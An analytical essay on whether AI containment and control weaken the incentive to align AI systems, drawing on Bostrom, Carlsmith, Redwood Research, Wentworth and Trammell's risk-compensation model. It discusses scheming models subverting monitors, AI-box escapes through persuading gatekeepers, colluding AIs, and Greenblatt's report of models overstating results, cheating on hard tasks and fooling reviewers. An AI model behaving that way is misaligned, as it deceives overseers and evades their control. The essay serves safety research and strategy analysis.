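# Whether reliance on containment weakens the pressure to align AI systems

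## Containment, control and alignment: the terms and the question

AI developers have two broad ways to keep a system from doing harm. Containment limits what the system can reach or affect, for example by running it on a computer with no internet connection. Alignment gives the system tendencies that fit what its developers and users intend, so that it would do no harm even with the connection. Most developers use some of each. How the two affect each other is less settled. Effective containment may give developers the time they need to get alignment right. It may also make alignment look less urgent, because if a system cannot do damage, a company can use it without knowing what it would do uncontained.

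Suppose a company has built an agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The agent writes software about as well as the company's engineers do. It has behaved well in every test, but the engineers cannot tell whether it would still behave well with free access to the company's network and nobody checking. They can put it in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment without access to outside systems, and have people or other programs inspect its code before anyone uses it. If the sandbox and the inspections are good, the company should probably run the agent, because the work is valuable and the agent could not carry out any bad intentions. It is harder to predict whether the company will then try to find out how the agent would act outside the sandbox. That research is slow and expensive and may fail, and the company is already getting the code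 it wants.

### Dispositions, options and control

A system's disposition is what it tends to do when it has the opportunity, as distinct from what it is able to do. An agent that could delete a customer database but would not, and one that would delete it but lacks the password, both leave the database intact, so an observer sees the same result. Containment limits what an agent is able to do, for example by withholding the password, while alignment shapes its disposition.

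The two agents are hardest to tell apart if the bad one is scheming, that is, deliberately pursuing hidden goals while appearing to cooperate. Much recent safety research, known as control, starts from that possibility. It uses containment and monitoring to seek safety even if the AI is misaligned and tries to subvert the safeguards. The word "control" also has an older and broader meaning. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, about AI far more capable than people, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the whole difficulty of keeping such a system safe "the control problem" and divided the solutions into two groups.

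Bostrom's "capability control" restricts what an AI can do, and his "motivation selection" shapes what it wants to do. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 6* (Danaher, 2014) explains that capability control is appealing because it should keep people safe whatever the AI's motivations are. *Superintelligence 13*, notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, lists the main kinds. Boxing reduces the AI's contact with the outside world. Incentive methods arrange its surroundings so that it benefits from cooperating. Stunting limits its abilities or its information. Tripwires test the system without its knowledge and shut it down if it crosses some limit, sometimes using a "honey pot", a tempting chance to misbehave. *Motivation selection method*, an encyclopedia entry, gives four kinds of motivation selection: direct specification (writing the rules or goals down), domesticity (giving the AI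 modest aims), indirect normativity (giving it a procedure for working out good aims) and augmentation (starting from a mind with decent motives and making it more capable).

Containment is narrower than Bostrom's capability control, which also includes rewarding an AI for cooperating. Such rewards don't limit what the AI can reach. Tripwires are hard to place in his scheme because they are grouped with methods of restriction, yet they produce information about an AI's dispositions. Bostrom wanted more than ordinary observation because an AI with bad aims may behave well while it is weak, so a clean record is little evidence that its aims are good.

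A decade later, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith drew the distinction differently in the essay *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* He separates motivation control, which shapes an agent's motivations, from option control, which shapes its options. In his simple model of choice, an agent compares its best "rogue" option, a way of gaining power that its developers did not intend, with its best option that stays within bounds. It goes rogue if it judges the rogue option better. That judgment depends on how likely the attempt is to succeed, what success would bring, what the agent would have to do along the way, how bad failure would be, and how satisfied it would be to carry on as it is. Carlsmith gives the example of an employee who is thinking of stealing from her company by hacking its payment system. The company can secure the payment system, which changes her options. It can hire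 people who find theft repugnant, which changes the motivations involved. It can also make honest work more attractive, which is option control in Carlsmith's sense but not containment.

In this model, the two kinds of control can substitute for each other. The more securely a company locks the payment system, the less it needs to know about the employee. Carlsmith views this more favourably. He complains that writers on alignment dwell on extreme cases, either an AI that people could trust with any amount of power or safeguards that would hold against the worst imaginable motives. In ordinary life, he argues, most good behaviour comes from a mixture of motives and safeguards. Societies prevent crime, for example, by making it difficult and by teaching children that it is wrong.

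The comparison with crime is only partly reassuring. It would be odd to claim that better locks have made parents stop teaching their children not to steal, but locksmiths and parents are different people with different budgets. An AI developer pays for both containment and alignment, often drawing on the same researchers and computing time, and decides for itself when the system is safe enough to use. This makes it much easier to substitute containment for alignment.

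### The early debate over boxing

People proposed boxing AI long before any AI was capable enough to need it. In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of superhuman AI, presented the proposal in a dialogue. One speaker asks why developers should not keep an AI in sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, "until we were convinced it was safe". The other concedes that this might work for an AI less intelligent than people, but says that a far more intelligent one would persuade its keepers to let it out, however good the hardware.

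Yudkowsky then acted out the argument in private text chats of at least two hours, playing the AI while a volunteer played the gatekeeper. He offered one gatekeeper $10 in March 2002 and another $20 that July if they kept him in. Both let him out, and he refused to say how he had done it. He called the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which is fair, since two conversations with a few dollars at stake and a human playing the AI show little about how an AI would fare. They do suggest that a gatekeeper's confidence that he won't let the AI out is a poor predictor of whether he will.

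The philosopher David Chalmers proposed a more thorough form of containment in a 2009 talk. According to *The leakproof singularity* (2009), a blogger's report of the talk, Chalmers wanted to let AI evolve slowly inside a simulated world, with no input from outside and nothing in the simulation that would serve as an exit. He thought this was both the most likely route to superhuman AI and the safest. By the following year he had recognized the flaw that a simulated world is useless unless people look at it, and once they do, information flows out and affects them. An AI that understood enough human psychology could use that to get people to release it, perhaps by describing the diseases it would cure, or even without talking to them at all. Chalmers concluded that confining a superintelligence was almost certainly impossible. He still recommended simulated worlds for the first systems, because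 they would probably let people watch an AI for at least an initial period before it had any power over them.

In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) examined a more restricted design, an "oracle" AI that acts on the world only by answering questions. They found that even this design presents considerable challenges. Bostrom held much the same view in 2015, when Hot Air's *How to create super-intelligent machines that won't kill us* quoted him. He accepted that limits on capability could be useful in the initial stages, but not that anyone could keep a "super-intelligent genie locked up in its bottle forever".

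The reasons for this shared verdict differ. Yudkowsky distrusted the gatekeepers. Chalmers saw a trade-off between usefulness and isolation. *Superintelligence 13* adds that even a securely boxed AI does nothing to stop a less careful developer from building an unboxed one, so boxing is like a slowdown in research, helpful while people look for a better answer. The notes also raise the possibility that this is too gloomy, since a well-controlled AI might be nearly as useful as an aligned one. In *Controlling the options AIs can pursue*, Carlsmith traces the field's traditional scepticism mainly to the fear that a superintelligence would find strategies people could neither anticipate nor recognise in progress. He considers option control most promising for earlier and weaker systems, and expects that superintelligence will also require a mature science of motivation control.

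So the early writers expected the box to be temporary, and several of them saw it as a place to examine an AI before deciding whether to release it. Yudkowsky's first speaker wants the AI kept in sealed hardware until its keepers are convinced it is safe. Chalmers wanted to check that the systems were benign before giving them access to the world. In the example of the company and its coding agent, the agent does useful work inside the box, and no one has to decide whether to release it.

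### How containment could weaken the pressure to align

Pressure to align AI systems comes from safety researchers, from customers who will not hand important work to a system they distrust, and from governments and the public, who may demand alignment after something goes wrong. Containment could reduce each of these pressures in a different way.

Reliance on containment could weaken the pressure to align AI systems, inside a developer or across the research field, through crowding out, where one kind of safety work leads people to do less of another. Researchers who would have studied dispositions may build monitors instead, or a manager who has funded a good sandbox may feel that safety has received enough money. Evidence for crowding out would be a developer that cuts its alignment work, or stops asking for evidence about dispositions before a release, because its containment has improved.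 A fall in alignment's share of the safety budget would not be enough, because the share can fall while the amount rises. A fall in the amount would not be enough either if commercial haste had reduced every kind of safety work at once. Evidence against crowding out would be containment money that came from ordinary computer security or from product budgets that would never have funded alignment research, or growth in both kinds of work together.

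Risk compensation, which means using a system more boldly because it has been made safer, can weaken the market pressure to align AI systems. For example, a company that would never have given an unproven agent access to its code does so once there is a sandbox, then allows longer tasks with fewer people watching. This need not increase the overall risk. If the sandbox cuts the chance of harm per task to a tenth, the company would have to run ten times as many equally dangerous tasks to return to the original level of risk. But the pressure to align weakens even if overall risk falls, because the company can now earn money from an agent without knowing its dispositions, and earning money from agents was a large part of its motive for learning them. The clearest evidence for risk compensation would be developers widening an agent's permissions and citing the safeguards as their reason. Unchanged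 permissions after safeguards improved would count against it, as would a rule, which the developer kept to, that allowed wider use only with new evidence about dispositions.

Containment might also remove evidence that would alarm people. If an agent copies confidential files, it causes an incident, possibly a warning shot, which is a harmful but limited event that leads people to take a larger danger seriously. A blocked attempt leaves only a log entry. If the sandbox contains nothing to copy, there is no attempt to record, and the engineers cannot tell whether the agent is well disposed, incapable or waiting for an opportunity. One could test this worry by comparing how people respond to similar conduct inside and outside containment. It would be supported if escapes led to new rules and delayed releases while equally serious blocked attempts led to no response, or if models that looked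 harmless in confinement later misbehaved outside it. It would be weakened if developers searched their logs, published what they found and retrained models because of it, and if conduct inside the sandbox predicted conduct outside well.

Containment could also strengthen the pressure to align AI systems. A developer that records and reviews everything an agent does will catch misbehaviour that a more trusting developer would miss, and a honey pot can reveal a bad disposition when no real damage is possible. Reviewing work also takes time, and some jobs cannot be done inside a sandbox. A company that could show its agent to be trustworthy would save money by relaxing these restrictions, so it has a lasting commercial reason to align the agent, however good the sandbox is.

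Containment may also give developers time to work on alignment. Carlsmith hopes for a "sweet spot" in which AIs are too weak to overpower humanity, given the precautions against them, but able enough to greatly improve humanity's position. Developers could set such AIs to work on safety, including the study of motivations, and rely less on restriction afterwards. Control researchers and their critics disagree about how far this plan can be relied on. It also depends on developers choosing to use the AIs this way, when they will have other uses for capable and securely contained workers. Their choice would show in records of how much of their agents' labour goes into alignment research, and of whether they change the agent as well as the sandbox after it tries something it should not.

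## The strategic arguments for control and for alignment first

Carlsmith's plan of putting AIs to work on safety while people can still restrain them is also the plan behind control research. *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, by Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris, argued for it at length in 2024. It was published by Redwood Research, a nonprofit that did much of the early work on control. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher and one of their main critics, takes the alignment-first view that only getting AIs' dispositions right can remove most of the danger, so effort should go there first. Neither side was asking whether control weakens the pressure to align AI systems, but they disagree about when the worst danger comes and what would cause it, and the answers largely determine how much harm a loss of pressure would do.

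### The case for control

Greenblatt and Shlegeris worry mainly about scheming. If a developer invests in both alignment and control, a scheming model can cause a catastrophe only when both fail. Redwood Research argued that control deserved at least as much investment as alignment, and that over the following eight years it would be a much more tractable way to reduce the risk from scheming.

One argument for putting control first is that it is easier to test what a model can do than whether it is aligned, because a misaligned model may fake good behaviour. Developers can test their safeguards by assuming the model is hostile and having people look for ways it could do damage. Similarly, companies that take security seriously can't prove that no employee works for someone else, so they design their systems to withstand a few who do.

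These tests are far from conclusive. Even if testers estimated the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model at below 1%, Greenblatt and Shlegeris would still put it at 5% to 20%, because the testers might have missed something. But in 2024 they knew of no technique that could show whether a model was scheming. A rough test of the sandbox is therefore more useful to the company with the coding agent than an attempt to determine the agent's motives.

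Advocates of control acknowledge that it will not work on arbitrarily powerful AI. It relies on people and trusted weaker AIs to check the work of the strongest models. If the gap in ability grows too wide, the checkers can no longer tell whether the work is safe, and developers will need alignment or something like it. Advocates are betting that AI will become extremely useful before it becomes uncontrollable.

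To show how much a controllable AI might achieve, Redwood Research imagined one that speeds up research by a factor of 30. If people would need 30 years to make all earlier research obsolete, this AI would need one year, plus perhaps three months to set up safeguards. An AI that sped up research by a factor of 3,000 would finish in a few days, but the setup would still take three months. The faster AI would therefore save only about a year, though it might be much more dangerous. This gives developers a reason to stop at the first AI for a while, and the plan depends on their doing so. A developer that kept advancing as fast as it could might have less than a year between building AI that is useful enough and building AI that it can't control. Greenblatt and Shlegeris hoped that the leading developers would be one to three years ahead of everyone else and would use that time carefully.

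They also counted it as a success if safeguards caught an AI misbehaving. They argued that everyone would then know there was a serious alignment problem, and that a shutdown until someone had a credible solution would become far more likely. In that case containment would increase the pressure to align. Shlegeris sounded less confident in Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (June 2026). He expected the evidence to be confusing enough that developers could partly discredit concerns about misalignment.

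Leading developers are now putting control into practice, according to *ControlConf 2026* (2026), an account of a conference that Redwood Research held in April with the research organisation FAR.AI. At the conference, representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic described what their companies do internally.

### Wentworth's case against control research

Wentworth (2025), in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, argued that control would make little difference to the risk of catastrophe even if it succeeded.

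In his simplified picture of the future, early transformative AI, roughly as capable as people, comes first and superintelligence follows. He expects superintelligence to kill or permanently disempower humanity unless someone has already solved some hard technical alignment problems, which nobody knows how to solve. Most of the danger therefore comes from superintelligence. People need the early AI to give them a correct solution to those problems, and an AI that never tries to harm anyone may still fail to provide one.

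In the disaster Wentworth considers typical, a company builds early transformative AI, and its alignment team asks the AI how to align superintelligence. The AI produces what he calls slop, work that looks fine at first glance but is wrong. In most fields somebody would try the idea and see it fail, but the only full test of this one is to build a superintelligence, which could be fatal. The team is also badly placed to spot the error by thinking about it, because it has spent its time on aligning near-term systems. The team believes it has a solution, the company goes ahead, and nobody notices the mistake until it is too late.

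The story has several variants. The company might never ask its alignment team to work on the problem, or might want the team mainly for appearances. It might ask in good faith but then implement a simplified version of the answer that doesn't work. An AI that has learned to please people might produce clever arguments for whatever ideas the team already likes. Or a researcher might examine the AI with good tools and conclude that it isn't scheming. The researcher may well be right, but the AI's solution can still be wrong.

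Wentworth describes control research as dealing only with deliberate subversion by early AI, not with honest mistakes that look convincing. He also doubts that its lessons will carry over to stronger systems, and says that most control researchers don't expect them to. He imagines, for example, an AI whose written reasoning has grown to resemble the records of a whole society. Nobody could read it all, and reading parts of it might not help. What the members of a large organisation say can have little to do with what it does, as when a charity discusses poverty without reducing it.

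Adding more stages doesn't change his conclusion. Each generation of AI would have to help solve alignment for the next, and a convincing error at any stage could be passed on. He accepts 2% to 20% as a sensible estimate of the chance that early AI schemes successfully. But he has heard many researchers give the same range for the overall chance of an AI catastrophe, and he thinks they have left out most of the danger.

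Wentworth says that a central path to disaster is early AI making people believe they can handle stronger AI. Good containment could add to that confidence and so weaken the pressure to align, although he doesn't make this link. Suppose a company's AIs have done research in a sandbox for a year without an incident. That is a good reason to trust the sandbox. Managers in a hurry might also treat it as a good reason to trust what the AIs have concluded about superintelligence, when it is a poor one.

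### Where the two sides differ

Shlegeris replied under Wentworth's essay that it described the main limitations of control reasonably well, but he found it very unconvincing as an argument for giving control less than, say, 20% of safety research effort. He thought stopping early AIs from escaping or sabotaging research on a large scale would be good in almost any future. An escaped AI might, for instance, push developers into building a superintelligence they couldn't control. He also counted getting useful research out of scheming AIs as part of control, although the field had mostly studied how to prevent sudden catastrophes. He had no detailed estimate of how much this mattered, because making one would require forecasting the development of powerful AI in detail.

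About eight months later, Wentworth wrote that he and Shlegeris had "identified a crux". Wentworth expects scheming in early transformative AI to be unlikely, or easy to fix compared with the other problems, and Shlegeris expects the opposite. Neither had argued the point at length, and Wentworth didn't think they had to. Elsewhere in the discussion he gave some of his reasons, including that reading a model's written reasoning might still work well enough at that stage, or that the AIs might fail to cooperate with each other.

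In April 2026 Greenblatt, arguing from the control side, published observations that support part of Wentworth's case. He wrote in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* that the models he worked with oversold their results, played down problems and claimed to have finished when they clearly hadn't. On very difficult tasks they quite often cheated without making it clear. These problems were worst when the work was hard to check. Having a separate copy of the model review the work helped, but a misleading write-up sometimes fooled the reviewer too. With reviews and instructions tailored to the problem, he resolved about 80% of one aspect and about half of another.

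Greenblatt now thinks developers are heading for "Slopolis", his name for a situation in which even highly capable AIs do poor work that looks good. He calls this concern pretty similar to Wentworth's, though he is more optimistic that some employees will notice and that remedies will help. His evidence is mostly his own experience with two Anthropic models, often on unusually hard tasks. He gave about a 70% chance that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, but was much less hopeful about tasks on which human experts disagree, such as aligning superintelligence. He expects the problem to hold back safety research more than capabilities research, the work of making AI more able, both for this reason and because companies will fix the commercially important cases first.

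Greenblatt doesn't read this behaviour as deliberate sabotage, which gives some support to Wentworth's view of which problem arrives first. It doesn't settle what happens later, because Greenblatt thinks the training that rewards such behaviour could also produce schemers. He would worry much more about them if models began to reason in a form that people can't read. For the company with the coding agent, the behaviour he describes is already a problem of disposition that a sandbox can't contain, because the agent's reports are meant to leave the sandbox and the agent can overstate its progress in them.

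In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith suggests a way around bad research that looks good. He separates experimental alignment research from research that people can evaluate only by thinking about it, a check he considers comparatively weak. He argues that AIs could do a huge amount of experimental work, including work on better ways to check the other kind. This answers Wentworth better than showing that the AIs aren't scheming, because it addresses the quality of their work. But it requires developers to assign many AIs to the task and wait for the results before building something stronger.

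The plan is still unproven. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, reports the views of Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who recently joined its board. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AIs will find the solution while AI progress is accelerating, but Wentworth expects that step to go wrong.

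### Whether useful AI helps safety most

Lucius, a commenter on Wentworth's essay, raised a different objection. If control makes AIs more useful for research, people will use them to speed up work on superintelligence at least as readily as work on alignment. The gap between the two kinds of research would then stay the same or grow.

One reply was that this argument counts against anything that gives AI developers more options, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. Another was that control speeds up only the research that a scheming AI would otherwise have sabotaged, so it helps safety more if such an AI would rather sabotage safety research than capabilities research. A sceptic doubted that it would have this preference, because a superintelligence might be as dangerous to the earlier AI as to people. Perhaps a better reason to expect safety research to benefit more, also raised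 in the discussion, is that capabilities research has clearer measures of success, so sabotage there would be easier to notice even without control.

One participant in the same discussion raised a version of the worry about market pressure. He argued that if scheming were visibly preventing companies from getting useful work out of their AIs, a way to get useful work from scheming AIs would increase the incentive to build smarter ones. This objection is strong against a developer free to use its AIs as it likes, but weaker against one that has agreed to slow down. Lucius said he would feel better about control if its advocates also worked for a pause in the development of superintelligence. They answered that they had never claimed control was a complete plan.

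In his June 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Shlegeris describes two situations that affect what developers do with better safety techniques. In the first, a developer shares safety researchers' concerns but is in a hurry, perhaps because a less careful competitor is a year behind. This developer will use a less burdensome technique to get more safety. In the second, a developer acts mainly because of pressure from regulators, staff or the public. It chooses measures that satisfy them, so a technique's real value has much less effect on whether it is adopted. Shlegeris expects both situations to occur. He has also become less keen on relying on a few people inside companies to introduce techniques that require little sacrifice, and keener on pushing companies to make larger sacrifices. This is a notable change of emphasis for a founder of the control agenda, though he hasn't given up on control.

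### Two stages or one

Another commenter on Wentworth's essay put numbers into his two-stage model. People have to survive both stages, so the chance of survival is

(1 − first-stage risk) × (1 − second-stage risk).

Suppose that the risk is 10% from early AI and 99% from superintelligence. The commenter assumed that a billion dollars spent on control would halve the first risk, and that a billion spent on alignment would cut the second to 98%. These numbers are made up, but in both cases the money roughly doubles the odds of surviving the stage it is spent on. The odds rise from 9 to 1 to 19 to 1 for early AI, and from 1 to 99 to 2 to 98 for superintelligence.

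| Extra spending | First-stage risk | Second-stage risk | Chance of surviving both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 99% | 0.90% |
| Control | 5% | 99% | 0.95% |
| Alignment | 10% | 98% | 1.80% |
| Both | 5% | 98% | 1.90% |

The commenter concluded that both kinds of spending are very good value and that the model is therefore no case against control research. That is true if there is money for both. With eight billion people alive, even the extra 0.05 percentage points from control would save four million lives on average, at $250 each. But the commenter treated the two as separate purchases. If control crowds out alignment, they compete for the same billion dollars, and Wentworth is right that it should go to alignment, which adds 0.9 percentage points, 18 times as much as control.

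In this model, a very small amount of crowding out would cancel the benefit of control. Control raises the chance of surviving the first stage from 90% to 95%. If the chance of surviving the second stage falls from 1% to 0.947% (0.9 ÷ 0.95), a relative fall of 5.3%, the overall chance of survival is again 0.9%, the same as without control. The second-stage risk would rise from 99% to about 99.05%, a change too small to detect.

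The 5.3% comes only from the first-stage numbers (0.05 ÷ 0.95), so it doesn't depend on Wentworth's pessimism about superintelligence. If the second-stage risk were 50%, control would still lose its benefit once the chance of surviving that stage fell by 5.3% in relative terms, from 50% to about 47.4%. Conversely, if research by controlled AIs raised the chance of surviving the second stage by the same proportion, the total benefit of control would double. In this model, control's effect on later alignment work can easily matter more than the early disasters it prevents.

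A single stage gives a very different result. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a company's new system is misaligned, and that a misaligned system will certainly cause a disaster if nothing contains it. Suppose also that the company's containment fails to contain a misaligned system 30% of the time. The risk of disaster is then 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%, compared with 30% without containment. If the company relies on containment so heavily that it neglects alignment, and the chance of misalignment doubles to 60%, the risk is 18%, still well below 30%. The chance of misalignment would have to reach 100% to cancel the benefit. These numbers are also only an illustration, and they assume that the company uses the system no more boldly than before. Economists who study safety measures have good reasons to question that assumption.

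The conclusions differ because neglecting alignment causes harm at different points in the two examples. In the single-stage example, the same containment applies to every additional misaligned system and prevents 70% of the harm. In the two-stage example, the harm comes later, from systems that containment can no longer hold, so containment prevents none of it.

The single-stage example is probably the better guide for an agent that writes ordinary business software, at least for harm the agent could do only by escaping. When agents help design their own successors, the two-stage example is closer. The same company may well have both kinds of agents, with some writing its billing software and others working on its next model.

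### When both layers fail together

The figure of 9% is correct only if 30% is the rate at which containment fails against misaligned systems. A developer could easily get this wrong by testing its sandbox on ordinary models, finding a failure rate of 30%, and assuming that the same rate applies to misaligned ones. If misaligned systems are also the most capable or try hardest to escape, containment might fail in 60% of those cases, and the risk would be 18%. If containment fails whenever alignment does, the risk is 30%, and containment has not reduced it. Redwood Research avoids part of this problem by assuming that the model is scheming. If every misaligned system were a schemer, its range of 5% to 20% would give a total risk of 1.5% to 6% in the single-stage example.

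In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), the philosopher Leonard Dung and the computer scientist Florian Mai examine whether different alignment techniques would fail together. They imagine ten protections that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the failures are perfectly correlated, all ten fail together 10% of the time, and nine of them add no protection.

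Dung and Mai compared seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that could make a technique fail. They found that the techniques that are easiest to adopt share almost all of their weaknesses, so combining them adds less safety than it seems to. These techniques include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training steers it towards the ones they prefer, a variant that replaces the human raters with an AI that follows written principles, and a method in which a weaker supervisor trains a stronger model. Dung and Mai recommend giving priority to techniques that fail in different circumstances, often even over techniques that fail less frequently. They describe their analysis as exploratory, and it rests on theoretical argument rather than measured failures.

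Dung and Mai left monitoring and other controls out of their comparison, although they thought these were promising as additional layers because they differ from the techniques compared. Applying their conditions to containment is therefore an inference, and it gives a mixed result. A sudden jump in ability could defeat both human feedback and a sandbox designed for a weaker model. If checking work is about as hard as doing it, raters will reward bad answers and inspectors will approve bad code. AIs that collude could undermine both training in which one AI rates another and monitoring in which one AI watches another. A rushed company may also skimp on all its safety measures.

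A model that only pretends to be aligned can defeat training by human feedback, but a well-built sandbox works whether or not the model is pretending. Containment also doesn't require good behaviour in training to carry over to new situations. Dung and Mai judge that six of the seven techniques do require this, which makes it the most widespread weakness they found. Containment therefore adds a lot of protection against deception and unexpected behaviour, but much less against a rapid rise in ability. Treating the failures as partly independent makes sense for today's systems, but becomes harder to defend as systems approach Wentworth's second stage.

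### False comfort from alignment training

One commenter on Wentworth's essay worried that control would prevent the minor disasters that alarm people, and that the first AI to get around the safeguards might then be powerful enough to take over. (Jan Kulveit has developed a similar concern into an argument about warning shots.) Another commenter replied that the same is true of alignment research, and that control might at least catch an AI trying to do something bad. The first commenter agreed about today's alignment training, because it mainly makes models behave roughly as people want. This commenter thought control could either give people time to solve the deeper problem or hide it until it was too late, and saw no way to know which would happen.

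Good behaviour after alignment training seems to have reassured some researchers. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* (2026) describes Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who quit his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work and thought current strategies would be enough. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even without further progress on alignment. Two people are weak evidence about a whole field, and they may be right, but their change of mind shows that apparent success at alignment can reduce the effort that goes into it.

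Others who have looked at the same models are still worried. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025), who works on alignment at Anthropic, considers most current language models pretty well aligned but is very worried about future ones. Researchers writing on Anthropic's alignment blog thought the field was unlikely to adequately understand in time whether its alignment methods work, and even less likely to know if it had succeeded. Greenblatt found Anthropic's models much more misaligned in his own work than the company's descriptions had led him to expect, though he attributes part of the difference to his unusual tasks.

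So the reply is largely correct, and containment isn't especially prone to creating false comfort. If anything, alignment training invites a more serious misunderstanding, because engineers whose agent has behaved well for a year may think they know what it would do anywhere, while those whose sandbox has held for a year know they have only tested a sandbox. But researchers who do even shallow alignment work are studying dispositions, and some of what they learn may apply to later systems. A company that has relied on containment alone will have learned much less about dispositions by the time it builds a system that its containment can't hold.

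In his June 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Shlegeris says he has been excited about control partly because outsiders can check it more reliably than they can check alignment, even at a company that isn't sincerely trying. That makes control a good thing for a regulator to require, but it could also work against alignment. Control is the easiest thing for a developer to offer, and a regulator that accepts it as sufficient will have less reason to ask what the system would do without the safeguards.

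## Formal models of how safety measures change risk-taking

The single-stage example assumed that a company with good containment would use its system no more boldly than before. The economist Philip Trammell has built a simple model of a lab that becomes bolder as its AI becomes safer. Under some assumptions, the extra boldness outweighs the benefit of the safety work.

### A single lab

Trammell's lab chooses one number, C, which stands for how capable its AI is and how widely the lab deploys it. Other people have already done an amount S of safety work. The AI then either causes an existential catastrophe or turns out to be safe, and the chance of survival is

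P = e^(−C/S).

More capability lowers this chance and more safety work raises it. If C is zero, survival is certain.

Trammell gives the catastrophe a value of zero and measures C by the benefit it brings the lab. Survival is then worth C + k, where k is the value of life without the AI. The lab therefore maximises

P(C + k) = e^(−C/S) × (C + k).

A little more capability makes survival more valuable but less likely. To find the best balance, set the derivative with respect to C to zero:

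e^(−C/S) × [1 − (C + k)/S] = 0.

This gives C = S − k. (If S is smaller than k, the lab does best not to deploy the AI at all.) Putting this choice back into the formula for survival gives

P = e^(−(1 − k/S)).

If k is positive, P falls as S rises, so more safety work makes survival less likely. For example, when k = 1 and S = 1, the lab doesn't deploy, and survival is certain. With S = 2 it chooses C = 1, and the chance of survival is 0.61. With S = 4 it chooses C = 3, and the chance is 0.47.

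In this model, doubling safety work S lets the lab double capability C at the same risk. A lab with k = 0 considers life without AI no better than a catastrophe. When S doubles, it doubles C, so its chance of survival stays at 0.37 whatever S is. A lab with k = 1 starts out more cautious because it has an ordinary life to protect. As the possible gains from AI grow, ordinary life becomes a smaller part of what is at stake, and the lab behaves more and more like the lab with k = 0.

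The result depends on the lab always wanting more capability. Suppose instead that it gains nothing from raising C above 3, perhaps because further capability would cost more than it earned. Once C reaches 3, the lab no longer offsets additional safety work by raising capability, so survival becomes more likely again. At S = 8 the chance of survival is 0.69.

The relationship between safety work and survival is therefore U-shaped. Trammell compares it to the history of flight. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' prototypes, nobody would fly, so there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early improvements made flying common enough for many people to die in crashes. Later improvements made each flight much safer, because airlines had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

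The same equations show how much the lab would value further safety work, which is one way to measure the pressure on it to align its AI. The table's last column gives the lab's gain per unit from a small increase in S, with k = 1 and C limited to 3.

| Safety work (S) | Capability chosen (C) | Chance of survival (P) | Lab's gain from more safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.30 |
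| 4 | 3 | 0.47 | 0.35 |
| 8 | 3 | 0.69 | 0.13 |
| 16 | 3 | 0.83 | 0.04 |

If containment and alignment both simply add to S, containment at first increases the lab's incentive to work on alignment, because each improvement now lets it do more with its AI. That incentive weakens only after the lab has as much capability as it wants. The pressure to align is therefore still growing when compensation is greatest, and it weakens once containment is making people safer. Redwood Research makes a related point that, with diminishing returns, capability research increases the safety budget of a reasonable but rushed developer.

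### Reading safety work as containment

In Trammell's model, S could be containment, alignment or anything else that makes a given AI less dangerous, because the model doesn't refer to an AI's dispositions. For the company with the coding agent, S could be the quality of the sandbox, and C the agent's permissions and the number of tasks it does. The model then shows risk compensation, with a better sandbox leading the company to give the agent more to do. It doesn't show crowding out, which Trammell deliberately excluded by having the lab do no safety work of its own.

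This reading doesn't fit Trammell's model exactly, because the model assumes that safety work costs the lab nothing and leaves the AI as useful as before. A sandbox prevents some useful work, so a company that tightens its sandbox is partly reducing C as well as raising S.

The formula also fits containment poorly when AI systems are more capable. In the formula, doubling S doubles the capability that the lab can use at a given risk, however high that capability already is, but even containment's advocates don't expect it to hold arbitrarily powerful AI. This limit reduces compensation, as long as the developer knows about it. Trammell advises favoring safety measures that protect against the medium-capability system a developer was going to deploy anyway, without making it much safer to deploy the stronger system it was holding back.

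Trammell thinks compensation will typically be more than complete when two conditions hold. First, life without the AI must be better than a catastrophe, so k must be positive. The higher k is, the more a bold lab puts at risk. Second, the lab must be using far less capability than it would if safety were no concern. He still expects compensation to be only partial in most real cases, partly because the second condition often fails. People also take time to react to a safety improvement, and the risk is lower until they do.

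One reader objected that AI labs show little restraint today. If they are already going nearly as fast as they can, safety work can hardly make them bolder, so it reduces risk. Trammell largely agreed about the present, but thought this could change once labs can build systems with enormous benefits and serious dangers, because they would then have a reason to hold back.

The objection is stronger for decisions about which models to build than about how to use them. For example, a company that keeps its coding agent off the network is limiting how it uses the agent, and a better sandbox could lead it to lift that limit. The objection is also less reassuring about alignment than about risk. In the table, as containment improves, a lab that already uses all the capability it wants gets safer but has less to gain from aligning its AI.

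### Different stakes and mistaken beliefs

The lab in Trammell's model never loses from safety work by its own standards. With k = 1, the value of its gamble, P(C + k), rises from 1 at S = 1 to 1.21 at S = 2 and 1.89 at S = 4. If everyone else valued the outcomes as the lab does, they would also accept the lower chance of survival.

Other people may have more to lose from an unsafe AI system than its developer does. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call the result the "dangerous valley" problem. A developer won't deploy a very unsafe system because doing so would hurt the developer too, and deploying a very safe one is good for everybody. Between these extremes, a system is safe enough for the developer to profit from deploying it but still too dangerous for society.

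Trammell's equations can show how wide the valley might be. Suppose that the rest of society gains as much from the AI as the lab does but values life without it at 5 instead of 1, and that C is still limited to 3. At S = 2, society's position is worth only 0.61 × (1 + 5), or about 3.6, and at S = 4 it is worth about 3.8. Society is better off with the AI only when S exceeds roughly 6.4. These figures are invented, but they show how a sixfold improvement in safety could leave most people worse off than no improvement.

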